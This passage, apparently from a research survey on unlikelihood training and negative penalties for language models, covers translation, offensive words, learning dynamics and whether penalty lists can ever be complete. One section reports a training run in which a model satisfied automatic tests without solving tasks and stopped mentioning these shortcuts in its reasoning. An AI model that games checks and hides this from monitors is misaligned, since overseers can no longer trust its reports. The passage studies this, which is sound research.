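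To mark the mistakes, Shuster and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which character was speaking, even from part of a reply. If a reply seemed to come from the wrong character, the loss penalised either the token that pointed most strongly to that character or every token that pointed to it. The rate of mistaken identity was 7.13% with the single-token penalty, which may differ from the baseline only by chance, and rose to 10.51% with the penalty on all such tokens. Both versions also scored lower on engagingness, and the share of replies without any problem fell from 76.0% to 72.8% and 67.7% respectively.

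Shuster and colleagues suspect that too many other tokens lead to the same mistake and are not penalised. The classifier worked well for choosing among finished replies, so it was not the problem. A model that reread its character description as it wrote made mistakes in 4.82% of replies. When the classifier also picked the best of several candidate replies, the rate fell to 2.23%, compared with 1.34% for human players.

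### Translation into the wrong language

The loss has worked much better on a fault in machine translation. Developers often train one model on many languages using only pairs that include English, such as Chinese and English or English and German. A tag in the input names the language to translate into. In principle, the model can then also translate from Chinese to German, a combination it has never trained on, but it often writes in the wrong language, usually English.

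Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, made bad examples by changing the language tag. They took a Chinese sentence with its English translation, replaced the tag for English with the tag for German, and penalised every token of the English sentence, while continuing likelihood training on the original pairs.

They tested a model for English, German, French, Romanian and Chinese on the 12 translation directions that don't involve English. The share of output in the wrong language fell from 62.2% to 2.2% overall, and from 99.5% to 1% for Chinese to French. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a human translation, rose from 7.6 to 16.7. For translation to and from English, BLEU hardly changed, at 32.3 compared with 32.4. The extra training took 0.8 hours of processor time, after 276 hours for the original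 training. Since the baseline had the same number of extra training steps, the gain does not come from longer training.

This fault suits a penalty for several reasons. The number of languages is small and known in advance, and changing the tag turns any sentence in the training data into a bad example. The penalty can safely apply to the whole sentence, because all of it is in the wrong language. The words that replace the penalised ones are also likely to be good. The model has already learned to write German after a German tag when it translates from English, so lowering the probability of English words leaves mostly German ones.

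Even here, the penalty corrected only the fault it targeted. In Romanian-to-German translation, the share of output in the wrong language fell from 54.5% to 1.5%, but BLEU rose only from 5.0 to 7.8, so the German was still poor. In a test with about 95 languages, translation quality peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then declined, while the share of output in the wrong language stayed low. Zan and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the bad examples.

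### Offensive words

*Joint Repetition Suppression and Content Moderation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) describes a penalty for using phrases from a banned list, a fault that seems as well defined as writing in the wrong language. The researchers, at Microsoft, applied it to a model that turns bullet points into paragraphs. Their "block loss" penalises the tokens of any listed phrase in the model's output. On test examples, half of which contained listed phrases, the number of outputs with such a phrase fell from 119 to 84, so about 70% remained. A filter that sets the probability of listed phrases to zero would have removed them all.

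Zhang and colleagues object that filters miss phrases that don't match the list exactly and make the remaining text less coherent. But their loss also finds phrases by exact matching, and their own example shows that it can make text less coherent. The outline stated that abortion is illegal in Malta, and the word "abortion" was on the list. The ordinary model reproduced the fact correctly, but the penalised model avoided the word and wrote that it was "illegal to carry out an unplanned pregnancy without the consent of the mother". It also wrote that doctors in other countries end pregnancies after the birth, when the outline had said before the birth. For the block loss, Zhang and colleagues report only the count of listed phrases and no measure of quality, so it is unclear how common such errors were.

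Translation differs partly because a translator that can't use an English word usually has a German one with the same meaning. A model that has to write about abortion without using that word has to find a paraphrase, and the loss doesn't indicate which one to choose.

Lists of words also miss most offensive text. Roller and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot on politer conversations, then checked its replies to Reddit comments. A word list flagged 0.6% of the replies as unsafe, while a classifier trained to recognise offensive language flagged 9.5%. Some of the classifier's warnings will have been false, but people can be offensive with ordinary words. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) adds that whether a remark is offensive depends heavily on the conversation around it, and that researchers still understand little about what makes something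 offensive to a particular person.

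## Whether a penalty reaches failures that were not listed

A list of banned phrases contains only what its writers thought of. Training against the list can still affect other phrases, because every update changes weights that the network uses for all text. Whether this helps depends on how far the penalty spreads and which text gains the probability that the penalised text loses.

### Malicious replies outside the list

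He and Glass tested directly whether a penalty on some malicious replies spreads to others. They wrote two lists of 500 malicious replies each, trained their dialogue models against the first list, and measured the effect on both. The models were small recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer. Each had been trained on either technical support chats (Ubuntu), telephone calls (Switchboard) or film dialogue (OpenSubtitles).

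These models hardly ever produced a malicious reply under greedy search, but sampling could produce one. For each malicious reply, an automatic search therefore looked for an input that made the reply probable. The threshold was the average probability of the words in real human replies. On Switchboard, a malicious reply counted as a hit if the average probability of its words exceeded this threshold, and on the other two datasets every word had to exceed it.

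In the table, the lists of 1,000 and 2,500 consist of the original 500 replies and paraphrases written by another model.

| Dataset | Replies penalised | Hits, listed replies | Hits, unlisted replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | None | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.49 |
| | 500 | 0% | 2% | 60.42 |
| | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 60.72 |
| | 2,500 | 0.04% | 0% | 62.11 |
| Switchboard | None | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.81 |
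| | 500 | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.91 |
| | 1,000 | 2.4% | 5% | 42.96 |
| | 2,500 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.51 |
| OpenSubtitles | None | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.81 |
| | 500 | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.90 |
| | 1,000 | 5.2% | 7% | 68.77 |
| | 2,500 | 4.8% | 6% | 74.07 |

The penalty also reduced unlisted replies, though usually less than listed ones. On Switchboard, penalising the original list removed 86% of listed hits but only about half of unlisted ones. Adding paraphrases to the list cut unlisted hits from 13.4% to 5% and then to 2.6%. On OpenSubtitles, the first 500 paraphrases helped a lot, but the next 1,500 cut hits by only one more percentage point. A longer list also means more training, so part of these gains may come from the extra updates rather than the variety of the paraphrases.

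The unlisted replies were close variants of the listed ones. The training list had "you are stupid" and "i will kill you", and the test list had "you are so stupid" and "i 'm going to kill you". Some paraphrases differed more, such as "shut your mouth" for "you shut up", and one turned the threat to kill someone into "i 'll kill myself". The test shows that a penalty carries over to small changes of wording. It is much weaker evidence that the penalty would reach an insult that shares no words with the list, or a threat that takes several sentences to make.

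The penalty's spread also did harm. For example, it affected common words, which He and Glass had to exempt. With that exemption, the models behaved almost as before on normal inputs, and their ten best beam-search replies overlapped by more than 90% with the original model's.

A second experiment, on overused replies, had a similar problem with the token that marks the end of a sentence. Every penalised reply ended with that token, so the model learned to avoid it and wrote long, ungrammatical replies. One contained the words "a real valid deterrent crime crime yeah". Exempting the token from the penalty made replies extremely short, so He and Glass applied a tenth of the penalty to it.

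With this fix, the most frequent reply fell from 37.4% of the Switchboard model's output to 9.8%, close to the human 10%. People who compared single replies preferred the new model's in 36.4% of cases and the old model's in 18.3%, with ties in the rest. But some replacements were no better. "I think that's a good idea" became "i think i would agree with that", which is just as empty. In a conversation about breeding dogs, the old model replied to a remark about long hair that it didn't know, and the new model replied "i 've been in a very very good shape".

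### How an update affects other text

The earlier calculation with four separate logits can't explain any of this, because in a real network the logits share weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for the effect of the sharing. If training makes one small update on a text u, the log probabilities of the next token in another text o change by approximately

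Δ log p(o) = −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

Here η is the learning rate and G(u) is the gradient on the logits in the training text, which equals the pushes from the earlier calculation with their signs reversed. K(o, u) measures how strongly those pushes carry over to the other text, and is large when the network processes the two texts similarly. A(o) converts the changes in logits into changes in log probability, taking into account that the probabilities must add up to 1.

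When a network that reads handwritten digits learns that an image shows a 4, it also gives "4" a higher probability for images of 9s, because the two digits look alike. In the same way, training against "you are stupid" makes "you are so stupid" much less likely but hardly affects a remark about the weather. This spread can be harmful as well as useful, because a polite sentence that the network processes much like an insult also loses probability.

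Ren and Sutherland then studied the spread in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 pairs of responses and tracked the probability of other responses that never occurred in training, including rewordings by ChatGPT. Rewordings of the rejected responses lost probability, though more slowly than the rejected responses did. This matches what He and Glass found. But rewordings of the preferred responses also lost probability, and eventually every kind of response that Ren and Sutherland tracked did too.

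### The squeezing effect

The lost probability went to the outputs that were already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. To measure it, they went through the preferred responses position by position and added up the log probability of the model's top choice at each one. Over eight passes through the training data, the average total rose from −113 to −63, while the log probabilities of the other responses fell.

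It follows from the gradient of log p. When training lowers log p for a token c, the most probable of the other tokens gets the largest upward push. But probabilities depend on how logits compare with one another, and a token that gets a small push can still lose out. After a small update, another token i gains probability only if

pᵢ > S − p_c(1 − p_c)

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens except c.

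Suppose the four tokens from the earlier example have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the penalty now applies to the last one. The right-hand side is 0.375, so only the first token rises in probability. With a step of 0.1, it rises from 0.600 to 0.613. The penalised token falls from 0.050 to 0.044, and the second and third tokens fall to 0.196 and 0.147. More than half of the first token's gain comes from these two unpenalised tokens. If the penalty applies to the 0.60 token instead, the right-hand side is negative and all three of the others rise.

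A penalty on text that is already improbable under the model therefore does the most damage to the alternatives. This is common in DPO when people or other models wrote the responses, because the model being trained assigns much of that text a low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that need little further correction but still produce a large gradient. It regards the effect as a failure to limit this gradient, not as an inherent flaw of preference training.

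The unlikelihood loss does have such a limit. Its gradient is that of log p multiplied by the token's odds, so for a token with a probability of 0.05 the squeezing is 19 times weaker than with log p. The sequence-level form also penalises text the model has produced by greedy search, which is close to the most probable text it can produce. He and Glass used log p, but only after searching for inputs that made the bad reply probable, so they too avoided the worst case.

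Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing probability into the model's top choices could make it repeat phrases, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which uses the same framework, also links the two. Training against another fault might therefore bring back repetition, which unlikelihood training was invented to remove. The byte-level model that became more repetitive after preference training on 218 pairs would fit this explanation, although a single run can't confirm it.

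Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive remedy was to train the model with ordinary likelihood on both the preferred and the rejected responses before running DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when the penalty began. This made the model slightly worse at first, and ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred its responses to the usual model's only 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO on both models, ChatGPT preferred its responses 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

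### When the preferred response loses probability

The probability can also go to text with the opposite meaning. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this with a very small experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In each run, they gave a model a single statement, asked whether it agreed, and used DPO to train it to prefer one single-token answer over another. The table gives the lowest probability that the preferred answer reached during training, averaged over ten runs.

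| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained, apart from variants of the preferred one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |

Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. In the first row, training a model to answer "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". In the last row, the displacement did no harm because the probability moved to other spellings of "Yes".

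With separate logits, the preferred answer could not lose probability, because DPO raises its logit and no other. But a language model computes each logit from two lists of numbers, or vectors, one representing the text so far and the other belonging to the token. Suppose that each vector is a single number and that the logit is their product. "Yes" has the number 1, "No" has −1 and "Never" has −2. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO raises the number for the text, because the number for "No" minus the number for "Never" is positive: −1 − (−2) = +1. If the number for the text rises by 1, the logit of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2, so the gap between them grows as intended, but the only logit that rises is that of "Yes", by 1.

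Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and training changes the token vectors too, but the principle is the same. When the preferred and rejected answers are similar, most of what they have in common cancels out, and the remaining difference may point towards something else. Penalising "Never" on its own would move the number for the text in the same direction, so the unlikelihood loss does not prevent this problem.

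For longer responses, Razin and colleagues found that the vectors representing the text matter most. They add up these vectors over all positions in each response, which gives h⁺ for the preferred one and h⁻ for the rejected one, and compute a similarity score:

CHES = h⁺ · h⁻ − h⁺ · h⁺

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and that the preferred one is more likely to lose probability.

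Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests reduced the share it refused from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. Removing the training pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a likelihood term for the preferred response.

### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), however, found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that a penalty can work without a good example to balance it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training raises or lowers the probability of each according to a score. Here the score came from a program that checked the final answers to 7,500 mathematics problems. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote eight answers to each problem. One version trained only on its correct answers,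 and another only on its wrong ones.

The table gives the share of test problems that each version solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is a collection of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a much harder contest. PPO is a standard method that uses both kinds of answer.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
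|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalising wrong answers raised accuracy on MATH from 63.2% to 75.7%, though no update rewarded a correct answer. The test problems were new, so the penalty reached wrong answers that had never occurred in training. Training only on correct answers did about as well with one attempt but made the model's answers less varied, and with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. (The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less reliable, because the contest has only 30 problems and each one is worth 3.3 points.)

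The gradient that Zhu and colleagues derive pushes the logits in the same direction as the gradients of log p and the unlikelihood loss. The outcome differs because the penalty applies to different text. Zhu and colleagues penalised answers that the model had just sampled, and improbable tokens seldom occur in such answers, so the updates that cause the worst squeezing are rare. Tokens that the model is almost certain of occur often, but the push on them is tiny, which protects grammar and standard mathematical steps. The unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on those tokens, so using it to penalise whole wrong answers would be riskier.

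The model also had good alternatives available. Before this training, it could solve nearly every MATH problem at least once in 256 attempts, so probability taken from a wrong answer had a fair chance of moving to a right one. An experiment with Qwen3-4B supports this explanation. That model can answer with or without long reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it without. Penalising wrong answers brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, almost equal to the 94.5% that the original model reached with long reasoning, so the ability was evidently there already.

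The same condition helps explain why a penalty worked against translation into the wrong language but not against mistaken identity in role-playing. In Razin and colleagues' work, "Never" was closely related to "No", and lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other.

Even in mathematics, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates with penalties alone. Also training on correct answers, at a tenth of the penalty's weight, prevented the decline and gave the best or nearly the best results in the table. He and Glass likewise needed some ordinary likelihood training to preserve their models' abilities, at a tenth of the penalty's weight on Ubuntu and at equal weight on the other two datasets. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. A weaker model may have fewer good answers to shift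 probability towards.

### What training changes inside the model

A model that has stopped showing a fault may still be able to produce it in other circumstances. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for evidence on this. In each of 23 models, they identified between 20 and 61 internal units whose activity correlated with repetition, and summarised the units' joint activity during repetition as a small set of directions. Strengthening this activity made every model they tested repeat itself more, so the units help to cause repetition.

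They then trained some versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat themselves more and others to repeat themselves less, using either likelihood training on examples or DPO. They did the same for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes. They compared the directions in these versions with those in the original model, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average overlap was 0.745 after likelihood training and 0.939 after DPO. In the versions trained to repeat less, it was 0.711 and 0.920. Running DPO after likelihood training did not restore the original directions, and the overlap for reduced repetition was then only 0.604.

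Wang and colleagues conclude that likelihood training tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the existing structure. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models trained with the unlikelihood loss rarely started loops but still responded to repeated text much as before. If the structure remains, an unusual input might activate it again.

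However, the evidence for this is indirect. Wang and colleagues did not test the unlikelihood loss, and their controlled comparison covers a single model. A structure that has moved can still cause repetition, so a low overlap doesn't mean the fault has gone. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not established what changes the behaviour when the structure stays in place.

### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

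Training can also remove the visible sign of a fault without removing the fault. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that penalised shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic test without solving the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

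Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common during the run. If these signs track the actual number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. It is not evidence that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, since the model may have found more of them because they earned a reward.

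This was reinforcement learning, which assigns penalties differently from unlikelihood training. But a program that marks tokens for an unlikelihood penalty also works only from the text the model writes, so it too would miss a fault that doesn't show in the text.

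## The argument that no list of penalties is complete

Each unlikelihood penalty exists because someone noticed a fault and found a way to mark it. According to the coverage argument, this work can never be finished, because a finite set of hand-written penalties cannot cover every way a text generator can fail. Most people would broadly accept this, but it is harder to say how much it counts against the method, because that depends on the range of failures each penalty covers and how much failure a user can tolerate.

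### Where the argument comes from

Critics of unlikelihood training have mostly made parts of the argument in passing, and one early critic had a different complaint. *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, a blog essay written soon after the method appeared, describes a beam search program that its author built for GPT-2. The program produced loops, so the author added a penalty for repeated strings during decoding. The results looked acceptable, but the author could offer little theoretical justification. The essay treats unlikelihood training as a more complex version of the same fix. It accepts that the method works in practice but sees no theoretical reason why less repetition should make a better model of language.

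This objection concerns the penalty's aim. A language model is supposed to match human text, which contains some repetition, so a model that repeats itself less doesn't necessarily match it better. The earlier calculation supports this, since a model that minimised the token-level loss perfectly would predict less repetition than people write. But the objection would stand even if the penalties covered every fault, so it can't show that a list is incomplete.

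A commenter in an online discussion of GPT-3 wrote that unlikelihood training seems to help but is "not a silver bullet" and "a bit ad hoc". *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, comes closer to arguing that no list of penalties is complete. It describes experiments from 2019 and 2020 aimed at making GPT-2 write tunes people like. Gwern thought unlikelihood training looked better than nucleus sampling as a cure for repetition, but did not know whether it was a full solution. Gwern also argued that nobody can write a simple rule that defines good poetry or music.

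In the doctoral thesis *Characterizing and Resolving Degeneracies in Neural Autoregressive Text Generation*, Kulikov (2022), one of the method's inventors, studied four faults: translations that stop too early, repetition, text that never ends, and dull dialogue. Kulikov wrote that "the list we tackle is not exhaustive" and mentioned translation models that invent content or copy long stretches of their input. Roller and colleagues similarly listed faults that remained in BlenderBot. Both lists show that work remained to be done, but they don't show that nobody could ever complete it.

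### The premises and two possible conclusions

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. A penalty acts only on the text that its rule marks.
2. Bad text is too varied, and depends too much on context, for anyone to mark all of it in advance.
3. Lowering the probability of marked text does not by itself favour good text over unmarked bad text.
4. Sampling or search will sooner or later produce the bad text that remains.

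The third premise follows from the gradient of the unlikelihood loss, which shifts probability from a penalised token to the other tokens according to how probable they already were.

For sampling, the fourth premise follows from arithmetic. If a fraction p of responses contain a fault, the chance of at least one faulty response among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is a million, this chance is about 63%. Large chat services answer billions of queries a day, so they would produce such a fault thousands of times a day.

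Search is different because it only reaches the most probable text. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) argues that even a perfectly trained model will often have a degenerate most probable output, contrary to the blog essay's claim that under an ideal model this text would not be bland or repetitive, since such text is improbable in English. For example, suppose that one in 1,000 translations in the training data is blank by mistake, and that a sentence has 10,000 acceptable translations, all equally common. A perfect model gives the blank a probability of 0.1% and each acceptable translation slightly less than 0.01%. The blank is then about ten times as probable as any real translation, even though 99.9% of samples are acceptable.

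Real translation models behave this way. *Machine Translation Weekly 56* (2020) describes an experiment that replaced beam search with an exact search for the most probable translation, which was often an empty string. One fix is to search only among outputs of a given length, but *MAP's not dead yet* found several kinds of degenerate output in Meta's LLaMA and judged that this would not deal with all of them. It instead used a trained classifier to guide the search, which found outputs that were more probable and better than those of ordinary beam search.

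If the premises hold, one could conclude that no finite set of penalties can work, or, more weakly, that no finite set gives assurance, because nobody can know that it covers everything.

The strong conclusion, that no list of penalties can be complete, is false if taken literally. A single rule that marks everything outside a list of 500 approved sentences misses no bad text, and a railway announcement system could use such a rule. The conclusion needs the further condition that the penalties must not also mark a lot of good text. Whether it holds then depends on how hard bad text is to describe, which varies with the task. For example, translation into the wrong language was easy to mark, and a penalty nearly eliminated it.

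Kulikov's thesis contains an even clearer exception, though it does not use a penalty. It proves that greedy search, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling can all produce endless text, even from a model that gives endless text a probability of zero. This happens when the token that ends the text never ranks high enough for the decoding method to consider it. Kulikov's remedy changes the last layer of the network so that the end token's probability rises at every step until it ranks first. Every continuation then ends, whatever it says. So a developer can sometimes rule out a named fault completely, without listing the texts that show it. (The remedy does nothing for the quality of the text before the end.)

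The weak conclusion is much harder to avoid. Even if a developer checks 10,000 outputs and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer could rule out a failure with certainty only by proof, as with endless text, and nobody has defined good writing precisely enough for such a proof.

### Why the number of strings proves little

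The number of possible texts can make the second premise seem obvious. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible strings of 100 tokens. *Machine Translation Weekly 56* points out that there are roughly as many possible 20-word sentences as atoms in the known universe. No list could contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

But a penalty can use a rule instead of a list of strings, and one rule can cover an unlimited number of them. For example, a few lines of code can mark any repeat of a four-token string. A text of 100 tokens contains 97 such strings, which form 4,656 pairs, and in a random text each pair matches with a probability of one in 50,257⁴. The rule applies to roughly one random text in 10¹⁵, which is still about 10⁴⁵⁵ texts of that length.

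The same calculation shows that the rule leaves almost all possible texts unmarked. Nearly all of these are random jumbles of tokens that a trained model practically never writes, so leaving them unmarked does no harm. Whether a list of penalties is adequate therefore depends on how much probability the model gives to bad text that no rule marks, not on how many texts go unmarked.

Lists of literal strings do have the problem that there are too many bad strings to list. For the music experiments, Gwern compiled a blacklist of well over 100 snippets of musical notation found in bad samples, with separate entries for long runs of the note B and long runs of the note G. A program automatically rejected any tune that contained one. Gwern also considered running each tune through a file compression program and rejecting those that shrank too much, as repetitive text does, but never got around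 to it. This single test might have replaced much of the list, but it could also have rejected good tunes, since the model was learning to write Irish folk music, which often repeats its phrases.

### Whether rules can describe even repetition

Exact matching handles one form of repetition badly, even though repetition should be the easiest fault in generated text to mark by rule. In this form, which Kulikov's thesis calls "structural" repetition, some words change from one copy to the next, as in the article that kept naming a basketball player to another team on another date.

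In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) collected newer cases of failure. They gave models short prompts made of unreadable symbols from many scripts, then repeatedly kept the tenth that produced the most extreme responses and varied those prompts for the next round. If 5% of responses show a failure after two such rounds, its estimated probability under the original prompts is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.05%. This method can measure failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

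In one response, the open model Qwen3.5-9B wrote "Wait, I'll check if I should mention that I can write poems" while planning its answer, ruled that out, and then repeated the sentence with something else in place of poems. It went through more than 370 different things, from stories and code to dragons, the soul and parts of the body, until it reached the limit of about 20,000 tokens. In a similar response, the same model repeatedly wrote about whether to mention another explanation for the unreadable prompt, such as spam or a copying error.

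This second response narrowly escaped Eshra and colleagues' own test for repetition, which uses the score

r = 1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄

where Dₙ is the share of n-token strings in the response that are distinct. They counted a response as degenerate at 0.99 or above, and this one scored 0.9899. It is tempting to conclude that rules based on exact matches can't see repetition in new words, but the case doesn't support that. A score of 0.9899 means that the three shares multiply to about 0.01, or roughly 0.22 each, so almost four in five of the strings were duplicates. The response escaped because the cutoff was so strict. Sequence-level unlikelihood training has no cutoff, and with n = 4 it would mark most of the words in every copy of the sentence after the first, leaving out mainly the new nouns.

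Another response from Qwen3.5-9B is even less of a problem for exact matching. The model wrote a polite request for clarification, labelled it final, shortened it slightly and labelled it final again, repeating this until it ran out of space. The response scored 0.9994, well above the cutoff.

Other responses fall outside a repetition rule. Mistral-7B invented both sides of a conversation about American history and continued it for nearly 20,000 tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano wrote that it should ask for clarification, but analysed the unreadable prompt for another 19,498 tokens. Text like this can be useless without repeating a single string. The rule would also miss the reasoning models that restate one argument in different words, because catching them requires detecting that two sentences mean the same thing.

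Sometimes the text is not even available to check. Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models for responses of at least 20,000 tokens. They estimate that such prompts cause them 1.3% of the time in GPT-5.4 and 0.03% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning settings. In nearly every case from GPT-5.4, hidden reasoning had used up the whole budget and the user received no text. A rule that reads only the visible response would have nothing to mark. (The prompts are gibberish, so these rates say little about ordinary use.)

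#### Rules that mark good text

A rule widened to cover more repetition also covers text that repeats for good reason. Suppose a model writes a 300-token song with a 40-token chorus that occurs three times. The second and third choruses each contain 37 four-token strings that duplicate the first, so the song scores at least 74/297, or 0.25, on seq-rep-4. That is close to the 0.277 scored by the faulty article about the basketball player, although the song's repetition is normal. A program could exempt choruses, but it would first have to recognise them, and a model stuck in a loop also produces text that looks like a chorus.

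A rule that works on one kind of text can also fail completely on another. Gwern's experiments used a program that OpenAI released in 2019 for training GPT-2 on human preferences. The program checked each continuation for a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and gave a fixed score of −1 to any that lacked one. OpenAI's researchers added this rule so that the people comparing samples would see text that ended with a complete sentence. They called it a crude approximation but good enough, and it was good enough for English prose.

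Gwern then used the program on tunes in ABC notation, which writes notes as letters and rarely uses full stops. Every tune scored −1, good or bad, so the model could learn nothing from the scores. Nothing had seemed wrong in earlier runs on poetry. The OpenAI paper mentioned the rule, but Gwern overlooked its implications until investigating why the music training was failing so badly. The rule was a fixed score in reinforcement learning, but an unlikelihood penalty on the same text would have had the same weakness, because a missing full stop indicates a fault only in some kinds of writing.

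### How much failure remains unseen

A defender of penalties can concede that the list will never be complete but argue that, if a few faults cause most of the trouble, covering those may be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how often the model produces faults that nobody has seen yet. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives an estimate of that frequency.

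Suppose that reviewers read 10,000 outputs, sort the failures into types, and find 40 types that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then

share of outputs with an unseen type of failure ≈ 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

If a type of failure occurs in a small fraction p of all outputs, the chance that it occurs exactly once among N outputs is about N · p · (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that it doesn't occur at all is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case it will account for a fraction p of future outputs. Each type therefore adds p · (1 − p)ᴺ to the expected share of future outputs with unseen types of failure, and about N times as much to the expected number of types seen once. Dividing the number of types seen once by N therefore estimates the unseen share.

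At a million outputs a day, a rate of 0.4% means 4,000 daily failures of kinds that no reviewer has listed. That may be acceptable for a program that suggests story ideas, since a user can ask for another, but it probably isn't for one that gives medical advice. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are.

It also doesn't show how many types there are. The table compares two models, each expected to produce 40 types exactly once in its first 10,000 outputs.

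| How often each type occurs | Types seen twice | Types still unseen | Further outputs needed to find half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 outputs | 20 | 40 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 outputs | 0.2 | 4,000 | 690,000 |

In the first case, another week of reviewing might find most of what is missing. In the second, the reviewers would have to read hundreds of thousands of outputs and write thousands of rules. They can tell the cases apart by counting the types they have seen twice. If there are almost none, the list is still missing most types. Real failures will be a mixture of common and rare types, so the early additions to a list help much more than the later ones.

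The estimate assumes that future users will ask for the same mix of things as users in the sample, and it counts only failures that a reviewer would recognise. It also depends on how finely the reviewers sort failures into types. If they record each insult as a separate type, many types will occur only once and the unseen share will look large, whereas a single type called "insults" will make it look small. The types should match the penalties, so if one rule covers all insults, they should count as one type.

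### Forecasting a failure that somebody has named

A different method starts from a known failure and estimates how rare it is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, studied whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a dangerous chemical in every test will still explain it to somebody once millions of people use it. Counting failures can't answer this when the count is zero. But a query that the model refuses still has some small probability of getting a harmful answer, and a program can compute the probability of a given harmful text by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

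Their method takes the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extends the pattern to larger numbers of queries. They assume that −log(−log Q(n)) rises in a straight line with log n, where Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies log Q by the same factor. For example, suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so that the exponent shrinks by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for 100,000. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 queries would then have a noticeable chance of failing on the worst query of a large deployment.

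To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of the queries and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the worst query, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of its forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities.

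A developer could use such forecasts to check whether a penalty has made a listed failure rare enough. They don't help with the second premise of the coverage argument, because the calculation needs a target text or some other test for the behaviour, which means somebody must already have thought of the failure. The forecasts also assume that the test queries resemble the real ones, and they depend heavily on which few queries happen to rank highest.

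### Adding to the list as failures appear

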